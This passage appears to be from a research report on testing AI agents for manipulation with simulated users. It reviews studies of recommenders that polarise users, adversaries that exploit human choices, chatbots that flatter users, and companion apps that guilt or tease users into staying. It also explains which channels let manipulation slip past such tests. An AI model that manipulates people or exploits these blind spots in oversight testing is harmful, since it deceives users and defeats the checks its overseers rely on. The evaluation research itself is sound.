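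Even in the first case, the developer can miss part of the problem. After the test detects manipulation, the developer trains the assistant to stop talking about other customers and runs the test again. The simulated effect is now zero, but the effect on real customers has only fallen from 12 points to 6, which is still above the threshold, and the developer has no further sign of it. Mixed strategies are therefore easier to detect before a repair than after one. A repair can also push the agent towards a different strategy, as when Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage bookings.

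The simulator may also flag a manipulative strategy by accident. An agent that wears customers down by keeping them up late will produce long conversations. A simulated customer does not get tired but may give in more often in long conversations, as Pi and colleagues' users did when the assistant had an extra turn. The test would then flag the agent because its conversations are long, while the strategy works on people because they are tired. The warning is still useful, but the developer may respond by shortening the conversations and still letting the agent hold them late at night.

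### Where an agent would get such a strategy

The fourth premise looks doubtful if the agent learned everything it knows from simulated people. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, and if the reward depends on the simulated outcome, exploiting a weakness the simulation doesn't model earns no extra reward.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a simple example. An agent recommended 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. Each user had a probability of clicking on each kind of article. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for the other two kinds. The simulation included one rule about how users change, based on research on social media. Showing partisan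 users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side afterwards, up to a limit of 75%.

The agent used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence recommending centrist and left-wing articles, which allowed it to identify their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it recommended mostly left-wing articles, which they did click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same three phases on partisan users who were not in its training data.

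The polarisation rule, however, gave the agent no way to change the simulated centrist's tastes, so the agent recommended what this user already liked. Nothing in the experiment suggests that real centrists are so hard to influence. They may drift towards whichever side they read most, or towards whatever makes them angry. An agent trained in this simulation could not have discovered either tendency, because the designers had included only one way for users' tastes to change.

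Kasirzadeh and Evans use a similar comparison to define when a recommender exploits "user tampering": it does so if it would have learned to act differently in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. A simulator is such a world for any channel of influence it omits. They stress that their environment is highly abstract and reveals little about how tampering would look on a real platform. Their results do show how closely a learned strategy can follow the simulator's rules. Repeated training kept arriving at a polarising policy, even though a simple policy not designed to polarise users earned similar rewards.

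A Q-learner, however, starts with no information about people, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about them before it interacts with a simulated customer. Pi and colleagues' malicious assistants had no training on simulated users, yet with a single instruction they produced fabricated expert opinions and small requests that grew. Akbulut and colleagues' model also used manipulative tactics without being instructed to. An agent can evidently bring manipulative tactics into the simulator. If a tactic works through a channel the simulator does not represent, training there will not remove it, because using it does not change the agent's reward.

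The manipulation tactics a pretrained agent learns from its training text are mostly ones people have written about. These tactics tend to have names, so a judge has a fair chance of recognising them, and a language model playing a simulated customer has probably been trained on descriptions of them too. The pretrained agent is therefore less worrying than it first seems, though a simulated customer that can describe a sales trick does not necessarily fall for it.

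This reassurance no longer holds when an agent learns from live users. Once a developer rewards an agent for real people's ratings, purchases or return visits, the reward depends on *h* instead of *s*, and any way of influencing people can increase it, whether or not anyone has named it. An agent could learn to vary its reply times because people came back more often when it did, without any representation of slot machines. OpenAI has already trained on feedback from real users, using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. If the developer then tests the next version on simulated people, an agent that learned from *h* is being tested on *s*.

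So the fourth premise is weak for an agent that learned only from the simulator, but strong for one that has learned from the public. A tester who knows the agent's history can estimate from that history how likely an unrepresented strategy is.

### What a clean result does to the odds

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the test, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent manipulates customers. If it does, there is a 70% chance that it exploits weaknesses that the simulated population represents, and the test then catches it 90% of the time. There is a 30% chance that it exploits unrepresented weaknesses instead, and the test then flags it only 5% of the time, the same rate as for honest agents.

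It is easiest to imagine 1,000 agents in this position:

| | Agents | Flagged | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulates through represented channels | 140 | 126 | 14 |
| Manipulates through unrepresented channels | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| Does not manipulate | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 169 | 831 |

Of the 831 agents with a clean result, 71 (14 + 57) manipulate people, so a clean result leaves a 71 / 831 chance, or about 8.5%, that the agent is manipulative. If the simulator had represented every channel, only 20 of the 200 manipulative agents would have had a clean result, along with the same 760 honest agents. The chance would then have been 20 / 780, or about 2.6%.

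A clean result therefore cuts the risk by more than half. The test catches 90% of manipulation in trials, but all the trials used represented channels. A developer who forgets this will estimate the remaining risk at 2.6%, when it is more than three times as high. Of the 71 manipulative agents that remain, 57 (about 80%) work through channels the simulator does not represent.

The probability that the agent manipulates people through an unrepresented channel has risen slightly, from 60 in 1,000 (6.0%) to 57 in 831 (6.9%). The test revealed nothing about such agents, but it removed most of the other manipulative agents from the pool, so those it cannot detect make up a larger share of what is left.

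The result depends heavily on the 30%. With everything else unchanged, the remaining risk is:

| Share of manipulation through unrepresented channels | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 20.0% |

In the last row, the test changes nothing. The share of manipulation that goes through unrepresented channels is also the hardest number to estimate. A developer can measure the 90% detection rate by building agents that manipulate in known ways and counting how many the test catches. No experiment inside the simulator can measure the share that goes through unrepresented channels, because those channels do nothing there.

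### Why more runs do not help

A developer who finds 8.5% too high may want to run the test again. Suppose the runs are independent and the agent passes only if every one is clean. Two decimal places show how little changes:

| Clean runs in a row | Risk from represented channels | Risk from unrepresented channels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68% | 6.86% | 8.54% |
| 2 | 0.18% | 6.96% | 7.14% |
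| 5 | 0.00% | 6.98% | 6.98% |

The second run nearly eliminates the risk from represented channels, and then the total stops falling. However many runs the developer adds, it never drops below 60 / 860, or just under 7%, which is the proportion of manipulators when only the 60 agents with unrepresented strategies and the 800 honest ones are left. Bayes' rule explains why. A clean result shifts the odds between two possibilities by the ratio of their chances of producing it:

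P(clean | manipulates through unrepresented channels) / P(clean | does not manipulate) = 0.95 / 0.95 = 1

Each further run leaves the odds unchanged. Real runs would probably provide even less evidence than the table suggests, because they are not independent. If the simulator misses a represented strategy once, perhaps because of a quirk in how the customers read a phrase, it is likely to miss it again.

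Making the simulated crowd larger fails for a related reason. Suppose belief changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 simulated customers meeting each agent, the tester can measure the effect to within about 5.5 points either way. With 10,000 for each agent, the margin shrinks to about half a point. If the effect is 12 points on real customers and 0 in the simulator, the larger sample only makes the estimate of 0 more precise, and the tester still misses the real effect.

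Detecting agents with an unrepresented strategy requires evidence that is more likely to implicate them than honest agents. A transcript judge might provide it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge reads the conversations of the 831 agents with clean results, catches half of the 71 manipulators and wrongly flags 5% of the honest agents. The risk that an unflagged agent is a manipulator falls from 8.5% to 4.7%. But if the judge recognises only the tactics to which the simulated customers already respond, it catches half of the 14 manipulators who use those tactics and flags the other 57 no more often than it flags honest agents. The risk then falls only to 7.8%. This overlap is a real possibility when the same model plays the customers and judges the transcripts. Pi and colleagues used the same two models to play the users and to detect manipulation, and in Kowal and colleagues'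 main experiments GPT-4o was both the listener and the evaluator.

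## Weaknesses that simulators learn from human data without being told

A simulator built on a language model can have human weaknesses that its designers never specified. For example, many of the people who wrote the model's training text liked flattery, and the model may have picked this up from them. Counting the weaknesses the designers left out would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much manipulation the test will miss. If simulators often learn weaknesses this way, the argument's third premise (that real people have channels the simulator lacks) remains true but covers fewer channels than it seems to.

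The reply gets its force from how these models learn. Training rewards a model of human choice for predicting what people did next, usually by minimising a loss:

loss = − Σ log π(what the person did, given what came before)

Here π is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, and the sum runs over every choice by every person in the data. Learning any regularity that improves the predictions lowers the loss. Suppose savings customers accept 40% of offers in the morning and 60% late at night, and receive the same number of offers at each time. A model that ignores the hour and always predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.693 per choice, while one that predicts 40% in the morning and 60% late at night has an average loss of 0.673. Training therefore pushes the model towards simulating customers who give in more easily at night. This emergent susceptibility would arise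 even if nobody on the team had thought about tiredness.

The records must include the hour, and the pattern must be common enough for a model to learn it. If only one customer in fifty behaved this way and the rest accepted half of all offers at any hour, the average improvement would fall from 0.020 to at most 0.0004. A model could easily finish training without learning a pattern with so small an effect.

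### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested the idea directly in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They fitted a small neural network to people's choices in a simple game and trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate the network. Then they tried the adversary on new people.

In the first game, a player picks one of two squares on a screen 100 times, and after each pick sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each pick, the adversary decides which of the squares would pay. It tries to make the player choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so it cannot pay out on the target every time and never on the other.

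The network learned from the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The adversary was then trained against the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the network picked the target. Against the trained adversary, the network chose the target 76.4% of the time, and 157 new people chose it 70% of the time. With equal numbers of wins, a rate of 50% would be expected, but no control group tested that assumption.

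In simulated games, the adversary first assigned several wins in a row to the target square. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the adversary assigned the other square's wins to turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square and so would not see them. It rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player choosing it and saved wins for later. If the player switched away, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unsuccessful try of the other square, so the adversary assigned the other square's wins to the turns right after such tries.

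None of these tactics came from a list of human biases. Dezfouli and colleagues chose which inputs the network received (the player's previous choice, its payoff and whatever was on the screen), but they wrote no rule about how people respond to them. They describe the tendencies the adversary exploited as implicit generalisations of traditional cognitive biases. The networks were also very small. The one for this game had ten units and a later one had three, according to the paper's supplement.

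Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the drop from 76.4% to 70% may have occurred because the new players differed from the 484 in the original data. Another possible cause is that they trained many versions of the adversary and kept the one that did best against the network, so part of its success there may have come from quirks of the network that people do not share.

### What a textbook player would have missed

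The experiment included a second simulated player, this one based on Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used. Dezfouli and colleagues generated data from 1,000 Q-learners, fitted another network to it and trained another adversary. They then swapped the two adversaries. These are the percentages of choices that went to the target:

| | Network fitted to people | Network fitted to Q-learners | Live people |
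|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on the human-fitted network | 76.4% | 55.2% | 70% |
| Adversary trained on the Q-learning network | 58.1% | 73.8% | Not tried |

The first row shows that a scripted simulator can underestimate manipulation. The strategy moved live people 20 points above the baseline, but it moved the network fitted to Q-learners by only about 5. A tester who had used Q-learners as the simulated population would have measured about a quarter of the real effect and might have dismissed it as noise. A tester using the human-fitted network would have clearly detected the effect, though somewhat overestimated its size.

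The second row concerns a tester who uses the simulator to search for dangerous strategies. Searching against Q-learners produces a strategy that works very well on them but, if the human-fitted network is a good guide, much less well on people. (The 58.1% comes from that network, since nobody tried this adversary on live players.) Q-learning is a respectable theory of how people learn from reward, so a carelessly written script does not explain the failure. The human records contained regularities that the theory did not, and the network learned enough of them to change which strategy worked best.

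### Lapses of attention and misplaced trust

The second game tests self-control. Over 350 turns, players press the space bar when they see a common symbol and must hold back when they see a rare one, which appears on a tenth of the turns. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols. It could not see how the player was doing, so it had to find an order that would cause errors in people generally. With a random order, people made an average of 9.5 errors. With the adversary's order, 139 new players made an average of 11.7, an increase of almost a quarter.

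The adversary placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, without bunching them so closely that players would be on their guard. In the ordinary data from 770 people, errors on the rare symbol became more common as the task went on, perhaps because people were tired or bored. The network does not get tired or bored, but it could learn that people make more errors after several hundred turns.

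In the third game, the human player is an investor who receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to 232 investors who had played against random repayments, then trained one adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible.

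In the early rounds, this adversary returned up to 75%, even when the investor sent very little, to build trust and encourage larger investments. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 new people, it earned significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random, though slightly less than it had against the network. Nobody had described this confidence trick to the adversary or told the network that generosity makes people trusting. The network learned from ordinary records that people invested more after a generous repayment, and the adversary learned to exploit that pattern.

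A second adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, also began with generous repayments and succeeded with new people. The network had learned how investors respond, and a trustee could use that for or against them.

Dezfouli and colleagues warn that their method relies on the network's predictions staying accurate in the presence of an adversary, although the network learned from ordinary play. An adversary has an incentive to steer the game into situations that were rare or absent in the ordinary data, where the predictions may be inaccurate. Statisticians call this difference between a model's training inputs and its later inputs **covariate shift**. The researchers kept their networks small partly to limit the problem. They also propose retraining the network on people's reactions to an adversary that failed, and repeating this until the adversary works.

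In all three games, the predictions were accurate enough for the adversary to succeed with people. But the games are narrow, with two squares, one key or five sizes of repayment, so hundreds of people playing at random cover much of what can happen in them. A conversation about savings has far more possible turns, and no set of ordinary conversations could cover them nearly as well. The success of these small networks is therefore weaker evidence about simulated customers than it first appears.

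### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Language models are trained on far more varied human data than the records of one game, so they might have learned more human weaknesses. The largest body of evidence concerns their forecasts of experiments. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would respond to each experiment's materials, then compared the simulated responses between conditions to predict each treatment's effect. Across 476 treatments, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

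Comparing conditions makes this a test of effect fidelity, which a manipulation test requires. Memorization is unlikely to explain the result, because Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* reports that GPT-4 did equally well on studies published after its training.

The version that Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 has slightly different figures, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It again found a strong correlation, and prominent open-weight models also predicted well. But the predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, as *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* in the German newspaper taz points out. The correlations were lower in a second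 archive of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that compare many treatments at once), but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

Doubling can cause false alarms but not misses, and if the factor were the same for every channel, the tester could simply halve the results. Misses come from channels where the simulated effect is close to zero, and a correlation says surprisingly little about how many of those there are. Take a simulator that shows no response at all to a randomly chosen fraction *q* of treatments and predicts all the others perfectly, apart from a constant factor. If the real effects average zero, its correlation with them is

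r = √(1 − q)

With *q* = 0.28, *r* is 0.85, so a simulator could show no response to more than a quarter of treatments and still match the working paper's figure. GPT-4's errors are probably spread more evenly than that, but we cannot tell from the correlation alone.

According to Bickley, the *Nature* study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to have a COVID vaccine. A model may refuse to write such messages but still help someone choose the most damaging ones from an existing set. A tester would want simulated people to have the same knowledge that makes a model useful to a malicious persuader.

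Predictions of real-world behaviour are also encouraging, though less closely examined. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used language models to predict the results of 276 field experiments in economics and reported an accuracy of about 78%. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and found that predictions improved even for studies outside the training data. However, their main measure is how closely the predicted answers match the distribution of people's answers, which is a form of level fidelity.

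All these models acted as forecasters and were given a description of the whole experiment. The next two studies put language models in the position of the person being influenced.

### People and AI agents on deceptive web pages

A dark pattern is a web design that tricks or pressures people into doing something they did not intend, such as paying for insurance because the box was already ticked. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into 55 real consumer websites and gave shopping tasks on these sites to 29 people and five AI agents that operate a browser. The agents had no persona or instruction to behave like a human. Of the 29 people, 25 believed the tricks came from the websites themselves.

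Overall, the people avoided the trick 67.5% of the time and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%. The avoidance rates by type were:

| Dark pattern | People | Range of the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3–14.7% |
| Preselected option | 44.1% | 13.3–36.7% |
| Confusing wording | 46.7% | 34.1–52.3% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60.0% | 45.2–83.9% |
| Shaming the user for declining | 85.3% | 82.9–97.1% |
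| Pop-up advertisement | 86.2% | 65.5–100% |
| Fake signs of popularity | 90.9% | 92.6–93.9% |
| Seemingly compulsory step | 91.7% | 82.9–91.7% |
| Misleading visual emphasis | 100% | 95.2–100% |

The three designs that caught people most often also caught the agents most often, though nobody had trained the agents to fall for them. This is good evidence of emergent susceptibility. A developer could use such agents to find many of the designs that would catch customers.

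But the agents did not always fail for human reasons. Several participants told Guo and colleagues that they closed pop-ups by reflex, often without reading them. Three of the agents received a list of the page's elements as well as a picture of it, so they could find a tiny close button that people and the picture-only agents overlooked. The same three agents sometimes saw a disguised advertisement with the word "Advertisement" cropped out. When two groups fail at similar rates for different reasons, a small change to the page can make their failure rates diverge. Larger print on the close button might help people a great deal but make no difference to an agent that already has the button on its list.

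The comparison also covers only how often agents and people fell for a trick, because every page contained one. To avoid the hidden-information design, for example, a shopper had to click on a line of text that revealed an extra fee. An agent that never opens optional text would fail this test even if the site's designers had not meant to hide anything. To show that the design *changed* the agent's behaviour as it changes people's, the study would need a version of the page with the fee in plain view.

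Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and any agent on any single type of dark pattern. This is weak evidence that people and agents are equally susceptible, because each figure comes from only a few dozen encounters. Even the gap on preselected options was not significant, though people avoided the trick 44.1% of the time and the weakest agent 13.3%. The human participants were also young and well educated, with a median age of 25, while earlier research has found that older and less educated consumers fall for dark patterns more often. Guo and colleagues recommend evaluating with agents first, then running cautious experiments on people.

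### People and their simulated twins

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired each of several hundred people with a simulated counterpart. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another was a Llama model with information about the person in its prompt. The other two were trained further on the earlier ratings, one of them with an adjustment for each individual.

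GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using a prompt with their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. It ranked the chatbots after reading the participant's conversations in one condition, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

The twins matched people's preferences very well as a group but much less well individually. The overall strength of preference for each chatbot correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 between twins and people, although this covers only four chatbots. A twin that read the person's own conversations picked their favourite chatbot 40.1% of the time, and one that held its own conversations did so 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants were not perfectly consistent either, as the chatbot they ranked first was the one they had rated highest in 68.8% of cases.

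For a manipulation test, the reasons behind the rankings matter more. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the chatbots' replies for several traits, including sycophancy. Holding the other traits and the length of the replies constant, each additional point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds that a person would rank a chatbot first by 1.18. The figure for the twins did not differ significantly. Twins also favoured longer replies about as much as people did. So the simulated users shared a human weakness for flattery, though no one had written it into their profiles. (The experiment did not vary flattery on its own, so something else in the flattering replies may explain part of the preference.)

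The twins did not share people's preference for a chatbot that acts like a friend. Kirk and colleagues call this trait relationship-seeking, which includes claiming shared experiences and encouraging an emotional bond. Among people, each additional point of relationship-seeking multiplied the odds of a top ranking by 1.12. For twins that held their own conversations, the estimate was 1.12 × 0.86, or about 0.96, which amounts to no preference or a slight dislike.

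This gap is small, but it matters because the chatbots trained on people's ratings had become both more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking. They had learned both behaviors from real people, who reward them, but the twins rewarded only the sycophancy. A developer who tested those chatbots on the twins could notice the effect of the flattery and see no sign of the relationship-seeking.

The twins also had a strong order bias of their own. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order of the four chatbots, so each position should have received a quarter of the top rankings. People gave each position between 23.2% and 28.6%. The twins that held their own conversations gave 44.9% to the chatbot that came first in their prompt and 7.2% to the last. An agent that learned to put its preferred product at the top of a list would look highly manipulative to a tester who used these twins, even though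 real customers might barely react.

Twins that share a human taste can still behave differently from people over a whole conversation. When people talked with chatbots, sycophancy on either side led to more of it on the other. A one-point rise in a person's sycophancy was followed by a rise of about 0.15 points in the chatbot's next reply, while a one-point rise in a twin's sycophancy was followed by a fall of about 0.08 points. The twins were far more sycophantic than people from their second message on, and the chatbots responded with less sycophancy. A test that lets twins talk freely could therefore fail to reproduce escalating mutual flattery, even though each twin likes being flattered.

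GPT-4o with a short profile is a simple simulator, and Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced ones exist. But newer models will not necessarily respond more like people. In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that techniques commonly used to persuade people also made language models more compliant, although newer models were harder to sway. Upgrading the model behind the simulated customers may therefore remove a weakness that the old model shared with people.

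### Two directions of transfer

Research on images has found a similar overlap. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a neural network mistake one object for another. Some of these changes also shift people's judgements of the picture, though much more weakly, while many others have no visible effect on people. A change that affects both shows that networks and people share a weakness, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses they share.

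Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment has the same limit. Their adversaries trained against the simulator, so they found only strategies to which it responds. Trying those strategies on people shows how often people share the simulator's weaknesses, but to interpret a test that finds no manipulation, a tester needs to know how often the simulator shares people's weaknesses.

The two can differ enormously. Suppose people have 40 exploitable weaknesses in some setting, and a simulator has 12, of which 10 are also human ones:

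share of the simulator's weaknesses that people have = 10 / 12 ≈ 83%

share of people's weaknesses that the simulator has = 10 / 40 = 25%

If an experimenter repeatedly trained adversaries against this simulator and tried them on people, they would succeed about five times out of six, assuming the adversaries found each of the simulator's 12 weaknesses equally often. The simulator would look very lifelike, even though it lacked three quarters of the human weaknesses. The share of its weaknesses that people also have determines how many alarms are false, while the share of human weaknesses it lacks determines how many strategies the test can miss.

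To estimate the second share, a researcher would have to list weaknesses that human experiments have already established, without first checking whether the simulator has them, and then run each experiment on the simulator. The share is the proportion of those weaknesses that the simulator represents. None of the studies described so far reports this figure for a broad list of manipulative tactics. A short list would also give an imprecise estimate. If a simulator showed 15 of 20 known weaknesses, the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

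The nearest substitute is a general psychology study in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. According to *The AI interviewer*, a later paper that summarises their work, GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted the sizes of effects. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, as when flattery works on lonely customers but not on others. The 47% figure is more worrying for a test of manipulation, because an agent that adapts to each customer relies on such differences.

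Not every psychological effect is an exploitable weakness, so neither percentage can simply replace the invented 30% in the earlier calculation of the risk after a clean result. A list of known weaknesses is also a biased sample, because a language model's training data probably describes many of them. A weakness that nobody has described may still affect how people write and choose, but the simulator has less evidence to learn it from, and researchers cannot put it on the list.

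## Human weaknesses that simulators lack or weigh differently

Few studies test simulators on manipulation that worked on real people, because few records of such cases exist. The closest evidence comes from arguments, chatbot conversations and sales talks in which a real person's reaction was recorded.

### Arguments that changed someone's mind

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded answers the successful reply with a delta symbol (Δ). In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. The researchers left out deltas that came after further discussion, so each success can be attributed to a single reply.

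Eight language models then judged the replies one at a time. The prompt told the model that it had written the original post and asked whether the reply had changed its view. To compare the answers with the posters' own, Chen and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so a model that ignored the text would agree with the posters half the time, however many replies it accepted. The kappas ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters on only about 59% of replies.

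A kappa of 1 is not a realistic target, because an argument that convinces one person may not convince another. But random differences between posters cannot fully explain the disagreement between models and people, because the models agreed with one another (kappas from 0.19 to 0.55) more than they agreed with people. A developer who checks one model's simulated customers against another's could be reassured when the two agree, even if neither closely matches real customers.

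The models made very different kinds of error. Chen and colleagues give errors as a share of all judgments, so dividing by 50% gives the share of successful or unsuccessful replies that a model got wrong. GLM-4.7 wrongly rejected replies in 30.9% of all judgments, which means that it missed about 62% of the replies that had changed a human mind. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite missed only 16% of them, but it also accepted about 75% of the replies that had not changed the poster's mind. Put as acceptance rates:

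| | Replies that changed the poster's mind | Replies that did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 38% | 27% | 11 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the poster | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as an observer | 24% | 17% | 6 points |

GLM-4.7 seems to accept few arguments and Gemini seems to accept many, but they are about equally bad at telling effective arguments from ineffective ones. Correcting their average acceptance rates would not help with that. (With equal numbers of effective and ineffective arguments, the last column is kappa times 100.)

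In the bottom row, the same Gemini model read the same texts, but the prompt asked whether the reply would have changed the poster's view instead of the model's own. Its acceptance of the successful replies fell by 60 points. All eight models became harder to persuade under this wording. A tester who switches from having a model play the customer to having it predict the customer's response may therefore get a very different result, even if the agent hasn't changed.

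Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply according to whether it appealed to reason, emotion or the writer's credibility. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 41.67% of the time and the models 24.34% of the time on average. The size of this gap is uncertain because only about 1% of the replies, some 60 texts, were purely emotional, and the human figure alone has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. If simulated people do underreact to emotional appeals, a test that relies on them could miss manipulation that works on real people. Most emotional appeals, however, came mixed with arguments, and when a reply combined all three kinds of appeal, it persuaded the models more often than people (66% against 57%).

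A comparison across the whole collection is more reliable. Replies that used words absent from the original post were more likely than others to persuade people, but less likely to persuade the models. Confident wording was associated with persuading people but made no detectable difference to the models. An agent that persuades people by confidently presenting a new angle might therefore have less effect on simulated people, or even the opposite effect.

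None of this is direct evidence about manipulation. The posters had volunteered to hear counterarguments. The models had no persona beyond the post and received single replies, not conversations. A detailed profile or a longer exchange might make a model respond more like the person it represents.

### Objecting to what the assistant says

People who object to an assistant's claims are harder to lead astray, so simulated users need to object when real users would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this with WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Huang looked for replies in which the assistant explicitly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. A simulator received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one.

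Among real users who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Users simulated by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the main simulator, objected 27.1% of the time after either. Other simulators came closer to the real users' rates, though only gpt-6.1-sol had a sample about as large as gpt-6-luna's. The Claude models each simulated users in about 200 conversations.

| | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
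|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| gpt-6-luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |

Sonnet and Opus objected far too often but responded to the assistant's stance about as people did. The gap therefore exists only in some simulators, and a developer cannot know whether a given simulator has it without measuring.

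Luna's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. Luna objected 16% of the time when the assistant endorsed an opinion that a judge model considered correct, and 58% of the time when the judge considered the opinion incorrect. Real users objected to 12% of the incorrect opinions. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

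Suppose a savings customer believes that a fund that rose last year is bound to rise again. An assistant selling the fund may only need to agree. Few real users object when an assistant endorses their mistakes, but a simulated customer like Luna would often argue about past performance. The tactic would then look useless, and the test would miss it because the simulated customer is better informed than the person it represents.

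In Huang's data, nobody assigned challenges and endorsements at random, and the two sets of conversations differ in topic and length. Language models also decided what counted as a challenge or an objection. With one alternative judge, the assistant's stance mattered almost equally for Luna and for people. Luna also often answered a challenge with a message like "I meant ...", which Huang did not count as an objection. Counting all of these messages would remove the gap between Luna and people. Counting half would roughly halve it, and half seemed about right after a language model examined 40 of them. The finding about correctness is more robust, because it held under every definition of an objection that Huang tried.

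### A goodbye that never comes

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a prepared farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and read the reply.

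In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The companion sometimes complained that the user was leaving too soon, suggested that it would suffer, or hinted at something interesting to come. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used no manipulative tactics.

De Freitas and colleagues then tried the tactics on people. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 participants sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or keep talking. These are three of the six conditions:

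| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| The companion needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| The companion has one more thing to say before the user goes | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Participants also rated how they had felt. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear "one more thing", and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies. Guilt explained none of the effects, even though some of the replies seem designed to produce it. A script that made simulated users stay because they felt guilty would therefore get the mechanism wrong, although it might still flag the companion that begs users to stay. In a later experiment, the curiosity tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so a fair test would not require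 simulated users to have a long history with the companion.

A simulated test can detect this tactic only if some simulated users try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of real conversations and found a recognisable farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, depending on the set. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. Suppose 12% of simulated users say goodbye and the app responds manipulatively to 37.4% of those goodbyes. A thousand conversations then contain about 45 examples of the tactic. If only 1% say goodbye, there are about four. A test that stops after a fixed number of turns may contain none, even if its simulated users could fall for the tactic, because the app may never receive a goodbye to respond to.

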